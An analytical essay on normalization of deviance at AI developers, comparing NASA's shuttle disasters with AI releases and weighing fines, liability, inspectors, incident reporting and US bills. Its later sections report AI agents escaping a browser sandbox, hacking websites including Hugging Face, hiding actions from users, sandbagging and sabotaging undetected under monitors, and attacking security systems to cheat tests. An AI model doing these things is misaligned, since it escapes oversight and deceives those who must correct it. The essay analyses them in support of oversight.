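An amoral calculator could publish the same essay. Disclosure can attract customers, please regulators, and allow a company to say later that it gave fair warning. A calculator would also weigh the legal risk, since a plaintiff could use a written description of the danger to prove foresight. The best sign of sincerity is a sacrifice that the company would not otherwise have made. Cancelling a finished model is a much stronger sign than an essay recommending that everyone slow down together, at least if the company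 did not expect the model to fail commercially or lead to a lawsuit.

For individual releases, a system card may begin as an argument about whether to go ahead and turn into a document that has to be ready by launch day. Robinson's account suggests this. He oversaw 12 of these reports at a company that, in his words, "sprints from one launch to the next," and he concluded that it was not taking enough care. If staff know the launch date before they know the test results, and every report ends in approval, the disclosure has become routine. Much like "acceptable risk" at NASA, it is then an honest label that no longer makes anyone stop. OpenAI's cancelled model shows that this process is not complete.

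Calculation and normalization of deviance can both occur in the same company. Its leaders may have seriously weighed the danger once and decided to keep competing. Employees who prepare later releases inherit that decision and have little occasion to reconsider it.

### The people who did not agree

Whether a company accepts a risk openly also depends on whom it tells. Specialists read system cards, but few people who ask a chatbot for medical advice do. The state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of telling parents that its products were safe. If that is true, the company denied to parents a risk it had openly accepted among specialists.

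An adult who reads about a flaw and uses the model anyway has given some consent, but children and bystanders have not. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's cybersecurity test, and the women whose photographs Grok altered may never have used it. Nobody can refuse the risk of human extinction, which Hubinger puts above 10%, the way a patient can refuse a dangerous operation.

*Challenger*'s crew were in a similar position, since nobody had told them about the cold O-rings. AI developers have told the public much more, but telling people about a danger does not give them a choice about accepting it. Amodei writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used," and that a slower pace would allow time for the debate. But only two of his three steps could give the public any power to refuse, and Anthropic cannot take those alone because they need other companies or governments.

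## What fines and liability can do under each account

People who never agreed to a danger can still sue the company that exposed them to it, and a government can fine that company. Fines and lawsuits are part of a deterrence strategy, which controls organizations by punishing harm or violations after they occur. Deterrence is the obvious remedy for amoral calculators, because a legislature can raise the penalty they expect, and a regulator can catch more offenders or bring cases sooner.

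Braithwaite and Geis argued that deterrence would work better against corporate crime than against street crime, where its results had disappointed criminologists. The police often cannot tell who robbed a house, but an inspector who learns that a factory has made its workers ill already knows whom to suspect. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* gives two more reasons to expect deterrence to work on corporations: companies exist to seek profits and avoid costs, and executives have status, income and reputations to lose. However, it finds that companies respond to legal threats less than the theory predicts.

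### When nobody expects the penalty

Vaughan thinks deterrence is inadequate because a penalty can influence only people who see that they might incur it. Managers who have come to regard a danger as normal expect benefits from going ahead and don't consider a penalty. Punishing them afterwards may not protect anyone either, because whoever replaces a manager who is fired or jailed faces the same goals, deadlines and colleagues. A fine can even make the problem worse by putting the company under more pressure to compete.

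She still supports punishment. She thinks people should answer publicly for the harm they cause and victims should receive restitution. But she objects to relying on punishment to prevent harm, and to the public's belief that the problem is solved once the guilty person is gone.

The argument about successors is strongest when the new manager does not understand what the old one did wrong. An engineer who replaced Mulloy in 1985 would have inherited his charts, safety margins and launch schedule. But if Mulloy had gone to prison over the O-rings, a successor who knew this might have read those charts more suspiciously. Nobody at NASA went to prison over *Challenger*, though its managers faced severe public criticism. The agency later accepted the foam damage that destroyed *Columbia*.

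A change of belief has a dramatic effect on the arithmetic. The imaginary developer that stood to gain $200 million from a flawed model put the chance of a penalty at 0.1, so only a penalty above $2.5 billion would deter it. That estimate included a 50% chance that someone would trace the harm to the flaw. Suppose the staff have now seen the same flaw in six models without a serious complaint, and sincerely put that chance at 0.5%. If the other odds stay the same, the chance of a penalty falls to 0.001, and the penalty needed to deter the release becomes

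$200 million ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = $250 billion

The flaw is as dangerous as before, but the necessary penalty is 100 times larger. Hardly any company could pay it, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Given that estimate, even a certain and immediate penalty for a lost shuttle would have had to be more than 100,000 times the gain from launching to deter a launch.

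### Whether the threat can correct the belief

Defenders of heavy liability can reply that beliefs can change, and that a company with a lot to lose has a reason to check whether its beliefs are correct. Liability can work this way even when the penalty is far too small to stop the release directly.

Suppose the developer is nearly sure that the flaw is harmless but concedes a 1 in 500 chance that it is harmful, in which case the chance of a penalty is 50%. The overall chance of a penalty is still 0.001. A test before release would show whether the flaw is harmful. If the penalty is $500 million, the test is worthless to the developer, because even with a harmful flaw the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × $500 million, or $200 million, which is no more than the gain from release. If the penalty is $25 billion, the expected penalty with a harmful flaw is $10 billion, so cancelling the release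 would save the developer $9.8 billion after subtracting the lost gain. A 1 in 500 chance of saving that much is worth almost $20 million, and the developer should be willing to spend up to that amount on the test. A penalty one-tenth the size needed to stop the release outright could therefore be enough to make the developer run a test, which would stop the release if it showed that the flaw was harmful.

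Insurers could help, since they risk their own money and took no part in the decisions that made the flaw seem normal. An insurer that put the chance of a $1 billion penalty at 0.1 would want at least $100 million to cover it, while a developer that put the chance at 0.001 would think $1 million a fair price. A gap that large ought to make the developer's managers ask what the insurer has noticed.

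The reply depends on the developer conceding that it might be wrong. A company that has fully normalized a flaw may not concede even 1 chance in 500. Tests can also fail to change anyone's mind, as Thiokol's cold-weather tests did in 1985. An insurer learns about a model largely from the developer's documents, so it may make the same mistake. The threat of liability is likely to have the most effect at companies whose staff still disagree about the danger, because it gives the worried employees a financial argument.

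### What studies of punishment have found

The research does not strongly support relying on punishment alone. Vaughan cites a 1992 study in which Sally Simpson and Christopher Koper examined repeat offending by 38 corporations that had faced serious antitrust charges between 1928 and 1981. Past guilty verdicts and a change in the law that made antitrust violations felonies instead of misdemeanours appeared to reduce repeat offending, but the results were not robust. A company's industry mattered much more. That could be because price fixing is more profitable in some industries, or because executives in some industries regard it as normal.

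In *Specific Deterrence in a Sample of Offenders Convicted of White-Collar Crimes*, Weisburd, Waring and Chayet (1995) tested whether prison made individual offenders less likely to offend again over the next 126 months. They studied 742 people sentenced in seven American federal court districts between 1976 and 1978 for crimes including bribery, tax fraud, securities fraud and price fixing. Judges send the worst offenders to prison, which would have made a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers estimated each person's chance of a prison sentence from facts such as the offence and any earlier record, and compared people with similar chances.

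Their fuller account, *White Collar Crime and Criminal Careers* (1993), gives the share of each group with a new entry in their FBI record, usually an arrest:

| Estimated chance of prison | Reoffended after prison | Reoffended without prison |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 30.8% | 26.5% |
| Between 40% and 60% | 40.6% | 27.9% |
| Above 60% | 39.9% | 37.0% |

People who had been to prison did slightly worse in every comparison, though Weisburd and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in their main analysis. Offenders who had paid a fine took longer to reoffend, but the researchers attributed this to judges' tendency to fine people who could afford it, rather than to deterrence.

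These results are weaker evidence against deterrence than they seem. Everyone in the study had been prosecuted, which may have frightened them more than a few months in prison did. The comparison also doesn't measure how many people never committed a crime because they feared prison. And most of the offenders were ordinary middle-class people, and just under a third were business owners or officers, so the results are little evidence of how the head of a large AI company would respond.

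For *Corporate-Crime Deterrence and Corporate-Control Policies* (1992), Simpson interviewed 59 top and middle managers and, according to Vaughan, found that most did not think in terms of deterrence. Raymond Paternoster and Simpson then surveyed people about whether they would commit imaginary corporate crimes. Vaughan criticizes this kind of survey for telling people the act is a violation. Costs and benefits made almost no difference to people with strong moral objections to an act, but the threat of punishment did deter those whose objections were weak. That is what one would expect if a minority resemble amoral calculators.

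*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review that combines many studies, reached a similar conclusion. It found that punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and less rigorous studies tended to report stronger ones. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, in an entry of the same title based on that review, rates such strategies "Ineffective."

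That label is too strong. For punishment of companies, it rests on 10 studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Regulators punish the companies that behave worst, so such a study can make punishment look useless even when it helps. Failing to find a clear effect also doesn't show that there is none.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the analysis, covered 58 studies. It found that among strategies used alone, only regulatory policy, such as inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did not do so in every type of study. Combinations of strategies had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals, though the studies cannot show which part of a combination caused it. Still, a mixture should do better than any single remedy if some managers calculate and others sincerely misjudge the danger. Simpson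 came to favour cooperation with most companies, backed by punishment for the managers who respond mainly to self-interest.

### The penalties AI developers face

Few of the violations in these studies resemble the release of a flawed model, which is often legal. The new AI laws mostly require developers to disclose risks and keep their promises, and the American penalties are tiny compared with the developers' revenues.

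According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most capable models and took effect on 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) lists the violations for which a large developer can be penalized: failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own published safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

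New York's RAISE Act is similar. It originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

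The European Union's AI Act allows much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). For a company of that size, the maximum penalties compare as follows:

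| Law | In force | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | Fines since August 2026 | 3% of turnover, about $1.5 billion | 3% |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, in under 11 minutes. The imaginary developer would have to commit 2,500 separate violations to face the $2.5 billion needed to deter it. The European maximum of $1.5 billion would not deter it either, because the expected penalty would be $120 million and the gain would be $200 million. That maximum would begin to deter the developer if the chance of paying rose from 10% to about 17%.

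California considered penalties closer to the European approach in a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power behind a model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

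The small American penalties may still have some effect, because a finding that a company lied about safety could embarrass it or help people who sue it. But SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, not for writing a permissive one. Marshall's managers similarly imposed and waived their own launch constraints.

These laws also differ in how they treat honest mistakes. California lawmakers exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis for the state Legislature. A manager who sincerely believes that a dangerous model is safe meets the good-faith half of that test, so the case would depend on whether the belief was reasonable. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so a sincere belief is not enough to avoid a fine.

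### Paying for a catastrophe that has not happened

Even under unlimited liability, a developer whose AI system caused a trillion dollars of damage would go bankrupt after paying a small fraction of it. If the system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. An amoral calculator would therefore ignore most of the harm in the worst cases.

The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to close this gap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A court would add punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe when an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, and the failure shows that the developer had taken that risk. One of Weil's examples is an AI system running a drug trial that deceives or coerces people into taking part. The participants' injuries are limited, but they show that the system will harm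 people to reach its goal.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage that nobody could compensate. The expected loss is $100 million. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that exposes the same defect. To make the developer face the whole expected loss, the court would have to add

$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion

in punitive damages after the smaller accident, even if that accident did only $10 million of harm.

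Heavy damages for near misses would be useful under either account. A company that acts as an amoral calculator would have to factor in the risk of a catastrophe whose damages it could never pay. A company inclined to normalize its warnings would find a near miss extremely expensive, which should make the event harder to remember as a success.

The practical difficulties are considerable. Courts would need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and at NASA such estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop in these cases. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003, in *State Farm v. Campbell*, that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation.

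Liability also has a limit that matters especially for normalization, because nobody can sue until somebody has been injured. The burned O-rings harmed nobody before January 1986, so Weil's damages would not have cost NASA or Thiokol anything until after the Challenger disaster.

### Negligence, recklessness and public warnings

A court can hold a company liable for negligence without finding that it was an amoral calculator. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, even if it honestly believed it was being careful. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula in 1947. Under his formula, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This resembles the amoral calculator's rule, but it counts the victims' loss instead of the company's penalty.

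For the imaginary developer, the burden of repairing the model before release is the $200 million it would give up. If the flaw would cost users $500 million, releasing the model is negligent when the chance of that harm is above 40%. The court uses the chance that a reasonable developer would have estimated, so a company cannot avoid liability by having convinced itself that the chance was lower.

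A company also can't escape liability for negligence just by showing that everyone else in its industry did the same. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats had lost two barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can fail to take precautions that ordinary prudence requires. Negligence law can therefore hold a company liable for a danger that its entire industry has normalized. But it does so only after the harm has occurred, and jurors who know the outcome may mistake a reasonable decision for a careless one.

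Recklessness carries heavier penalties and is closer to what people mean by amoral calculation, because it means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over a Pinto fire, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, finding that Ford had put off correcting the defect after balancing lives against profits.

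A developer that publishes a risk before accepting it can hardly deny knowing about it, which makes one part of such a case easy to prove. But knowledge alone is not recklessness, which also depends on whether the developer had good reasons to accept the risk and took the precautions it could. A surgeon who knows that 8% of patients die from an operation may still be right to perform it. Arguing that a less careful competitor would have released something worse is unlikely to help the developer much, for the same reason that other tugs' lack of radios did not help the tug owner.

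A public warning can weaken a claim that the company hid the danger, and a user who understood the warning may have accepted some of the risk. The warning is little defense against claims by bystanders, who may never have seen it. American product law also generally expects a manufacturer to remove a danger, not just warn about it, when a reasonable alternative design would do so. Describing a chatbot's failures with suicidal users in a system card would therefore not excuse a developer that could have fixed them at modest cost.

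If courts treat these disclosures mainly as evidence against developers, company lawyers will want them vaguer and may discourage staff from looking for flaws. Weil favours strict liability for dangerous AI development, which would make a developer pay for the harm even if it was careful. A company would then gain little by staying ignorant, because it would owe the same compensation for a flaw it never looked for as for one it described in its system card.

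## Inspectors, authority to stop a release and incident reporting

Even strict liability makes a developer pay only after somebody has been hurt. Vaughan wanted regulators to step in earlier, and in 1998 she called for wider use of a compliance strategy, in which regulators visit often, negotiate over how to meet the rules and keep sanctions in reserve. Regulators already favour this approach for hazardous materials and risky technologies, where the possible harm is too great to act only after it happens.

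### A remedy for each cause

To counter structural secrecy, Vaughan borrowed an idea from Christopher Stone, who in 1975 urged regulators to look at how a company makes decisions rather than what it decides. A legal settlement could require a company to improve its internal reporting, admit government inspectors and protect whistleblowers. Under such a settlement, an AI company might have to send its board the testers' original findings along with the summary. A similar rule would have helped at NASA in February 1985, when an 18-page analysis of cold-weather damage was reduced to a chart or two by the time it reached headquarters.

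Vaughan also expected an inspector who was often on site to notice things that employees took for granted. After the nozzle joint failure of April 1985, an outsider might have asked why the engineers still trusted their calculated maximum for erosion when one O-ring had exceeded it by 90%.

Her remedy for production pressure was to make top executives match their goals to their resources. If a company cuts staff and keeps its targets, the remaining employees are more likely to break rules, even if nobody tells them to. Suppose that testing an AI model properly takes 120 person-weeks and a company has 20 testers, so each model needs six weeks. If executives plan a release every four weeks, the testers have to skip a third of the work. A regulator could insist on 30 testers or a slower schedule without proving that anyone had ordered a shortcut.

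An amoral calculator would try to get around these safeguards. Vaughan conceded that frequent visits by inspectors might lead some employees to hide their violations more carefully. Executives could also call product staff "testers," or discuss an awkward result by phone so that no record reached the inspector.

Whistleblowers are harder to evade, because hiding a danger usually requires several people to keep quiet. If ten employees know about a danger and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 10%, the overall chance rises to about 65%. But this works only if employees recognize that something is wrong. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore work better against calculation than against normalization, although Vaughan proposed it to address structural secrecy.

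### What NASA changed, and *Columbia*

NASA made large changes after *Challenger* and did not fly the shuttle again until September 1988. It redesigned the booster joint with a third O-ring and heaters, and the new joint never caused an accident. It also set up a safety office at headquarters, whose director reported to the head of the agency. The Reagan administration stopped the shuttle from launching commercial satellites, which removed one source of schedule pressure.

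On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external tank and struck the left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the pictures. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the wing through a hole. The shuttle broke up over Texas, and all seven crew members died.

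The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organization had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had. The shuttle's original specification did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, but foam had hit it since the first flight, and NASA had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. Engineers who feared for *Columbia*'s wing had to prove it was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986, and they could hardly do that without pictures of the wing.

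The Board found that NASA had not corrected the institutional causes of the *Challenger* disaster. The new headquarters office set safety policy but did not run the shuttle's safety work, and safety staff at the space centers still depended on the shuttle program for money. The program was also under pressure again. It had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA had committed to delivering a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

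Vaughan worked for the Board and helped to write its comparison of the two accidents, so the comparison is not independent confirmation of her theory. The shuttle made 87 safe flights between the accidents. If every flight in its history had carried the same risk, 2 in 135, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been about 27%, so the record does not show whether the reforms made the shuttle safer.

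*Columbia* is better evidence about the safety office. NASA's safety office looked independent on an organization chart but could not easily interrupt the work. The Board recommended a separately funded technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers of them, so that managers with a schedule to meet could no longer grant waivers for their own hardware.

### Evidence, vetoes and written answers

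*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recommends similar independence for safety teams at AI companies. The teams would report outside the chain of managers responsible for launches, and those managers could not overrule a decision to delay or halt a release. A developer would release each model in stages and need positive evidence of safety before starting the next stage.

NASA required Thiokol to show before every flight that its motors were ready, and the work group always had a calculation that satisfied the reviewers. A demand for evidence therefore offers little protection if the people who want to go ahead can decide afterwards how much is enough. Someone has to set the standard before the results arrive, and someone outside the group has to judge whether the AI model meets it.

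An amorally calculating developer would look for a safety test its model could pass. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a test by luck. If the developer runs ten independent versions and publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Requiring the developer to register its tests in advance and report every run would make this harder.

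Executives can weaken a safety team that has a veto by appointing a compliant leader, cutting its budget or bypassing it on a release, as Mira Murati's testimony suggests Sam Altman tried to do at OpenAI. Barkett and colleagues want safety findings to be sent outside the company as well. A regulator could then notice if a model had been released without any.

The team can also be sincere and wrong, since its members work beside the people whose judgement they are supposed to check. Barkett and colleagues suggest that staff hold a "pre-mortem" before each release, in which they imagine that the release has ended badly and work out which decisions led there. This gives people permission to voice a doubt that might otherwise sound disloyal. But a company that holds one before every launch may eventually treat it as routine paperwork.

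They would also require managers to answer safety objections in writing, and would send the objections to someone who is not under pressure to launch. That could have changed what happened the night before *Challenger*'s launch, because Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, would have received the engineers' objection to the cold. The call he got that night was about parachutes. An amoral calculator would dislike the rule because every written objection makes it harder to deny in court that the harm was foreseen. But people can also answer objections sincerely and still answer them badly, as NASA's engineers did for years with the burned O-rings.

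### The threshold that delayed Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is an example of a company using a standard it had set in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help.

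On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and that they were now sufficient. It released Astra on 3 September.

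In April 2025, OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update because its testers had only a vague feeling that something was wrong. But in August 2026, it stopped some of the work because of a danger it could not rule out. OpenAI had also created the framework long before anyone knew which launch it would delay, so nobody could have designed it to suit Astra.

The delay was short, though, with only 27 days between the announcement and the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the original release date was unclear, so outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up. The delay also came just after agents had escaped from an OpenAI test, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing, so an amoral calculator might have waited a month too. And a company can rewrite its own framework, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

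Crossing the threshold obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were good enough. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the older model. It did not refuse the remaining requests, about 1 in 12, and OpenAI relied on further layers of protection to catch them.

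OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a more troubling result on the day of the release: Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI answered that these conditions were artificial and that Astra was less likely overall to break safety restrictions. That answer is reasonable, but it rests partly on tests of the model's behaviour, which are less reassuring if the model can fake its results. OpenAI took this risk openly. The threshold Astra had crossed concerned cyberattacks, so it did not require the company to wait until it could monitor Astra as well as the previous model.

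At the end of September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" when the company weighed that persistence against unauthorized behaviour. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to consider blocking a launch on qualitative evidence. It listened to worried staff before this release, which Thiokol's managers had failed to do.

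### Reporting and investigating incidents

A threshold covers only dangers that someone anticipated. For unanticipated ones, Altman has suggested copying aviation. In September 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology," and praised the two American agencies that regulate flying and investigate crashes. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to learn as much as possible from each accident, and to slow down if safety could not keep ahead of capabilities.

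The comparison with aviation supports more regulation than Altman's remarks might suggest. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings. AI developers in the United States had no equivalent of either when Altman spoke. A company that copied only aviation's habit of learning from accidents would still be practising iterative deployment.

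The aviation industry also learns from mistakes that hurt nobody. Pilots, mechanics and others can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. Barkett and colleagues recommend a no-fault system modelled on this one for AI.

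No-fault reporting is a suitable remedy for normalization of deviance because staff who expect no punishment have less reason to keep a strange result to themselves, and outside analysts may see a pattern in cases that each looked harmless. An amoral calculator would either report nothing or report a deliberate violation as an accident to escape the penalty, so the aviation system's exclusion of deliberate acts is also worth copying. Serious incidents need a separate, compulsory channel with penalties for failing to report.

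OpenAI's record shows the weakness of leaving disclosure to the company. In May 2026 its agents hacked into a German website and used it as a message board. The public learned of this in September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept it "under wraps" (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Other developers could have used the warning, though the officials may have wanted to finish investigating first.

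A compulsory system has to define what to report. A definition that requires injury would have missed every O-ring warning before *Challenger*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an early congressional draft with state laws. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, which would have helped capture near misses. But unlike the state laws, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. That is a serious omission because such a case may be the most important warning a company gets, even if it does no damage.

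METR, an independent evaluator, wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outside researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. It made the proposal after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two months earlier, it had published 44 cases in which agents from several developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes hiding what they had done. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search training data and interview staff. A full investigation could take months, so the company might publish the basic facts first.

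METR's questions are mostly about what the model was trying to do, whether it would have gone further, and which training encouraged the behaviour. To test for normalization, investigators also need to ask why the on-call staff advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the test, what they had seen in earlier tests, and who had told them it was ordinary. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events from 7 to 13 July, so METR could not answer these questions about the staff.

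Those questions would also help to expose an amoral calculator, provided investigators could demand documents. A company that chooses the investigator, the dates and the files can appear open while hiding whatever would embarrass it most.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

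| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards for internal use and for release |
| Other notable feature | The least prescriptive of the three | A licensing system for advanced models | Limits on the pace of development, and liability for unintended harm to third parties |

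The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Vaughan's remedies. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were never on sale. The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. A limit on every American developer would relieve some of the production pressure that a single company cannot relieve without falling behind, although pressure from foreign competitors would remain.

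Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself." Her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, about 20 times the interval between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the model's release.

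The dispute over who should do the checking is partly about speed. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom supported the original FRONTIER Act, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because AI moves faster than legislation, according to Capitol Releases. Competing verifiers might develop better tests than a single agency. But if developers can choose and pay their verifiers, an amorally calculating company will pick a lenient one, and strict verifiers will lose business. Regulators could prevent this by assigning verifiers to companies and paying them from a common fund. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

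Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest, but the government needs enough skilled ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal, warned that a compulsory assessment is effective only if the government's AI testing center can keep up with every major release. It added that a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers.

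Regulators paid by the government can still be captured, meaning that they come to serve the company they regulate. Barkett and colleagues describe how FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about the Boeing 737 MAX. An evaluator who spends years inside an AI company may start to share its view of what is normal, or hope for a job there. The American nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at every power plant, limits how long each can stay at one site. An AI regulator could do the same and also restrict evaluators from later working for the companies they evaluated. The drawback of rotation is that a newcomer needs months to understand a developer's systems and is easier to mislead during that time.

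In September, Schiff wrote of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Whether they remain independent will depend less on where they work than on who can dismiss them and whether they can publish a finding that both the company and their own superiors would prefer to suppress.

### When the regulator cannot tell

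A regulator that finds an unreported incident will seldom know at first whether the company concealed it, misunderstood it or had stopped noticing such incidents. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid for this situation. The regulator starts at the base, where most cases end, by persuading and advising. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, civil penalties and criminal prosecution, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. It becomes more lenient again when the company cooperates.

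A company's response to a friendly warning gives the regulator some information about its motives. Suppose 20% of companies are calculators, as Kagan and Bardach roughly guessed in 1982, and that after a warning calculators repeat the violation 80% of the time and other companies 20% of the time. A company that repeats it once then has a 50% chance of being a calculator, and one that repeats it twice has an 80% chance. Starting with advice spares most well-meaning companies a fine they would learn nothing from, while calculators learn that the penalty rises with each repetition.

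The inference can go wrong in both directions. A company that has normalized a flaw may repeat the violation because it sincerely thinks the regulator is mistaken. An outside test or an on-site evaluator may then be more useful than a larger fine. A clever, calculating company will apologize, cooperate visibly and hide the next incident better. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about regulatory capture, and proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in the negotiations. A company would then have to win over its critics as well as its inspector. For AI, some of those critics would need security clearance or confidentiality agreements, because details of a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers.

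Gentle treatment works only if the company believes the regulator can move up the pyramid to harsher penalties. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj points to the nuclear industry as a model for AI companies that want to regulate themselves before one firm's recklessness discredits them all. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, but they also answered to a government regulator that could shut down a reactor.

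Baldwin and Black objected that when the risk is catastrophic, it may be too dangerous for a regulator to start with the mildest measures and escalate. This objection is especially serious for AI, because if a company ignores a first warning about a dangerous model, there might not be time for a second.

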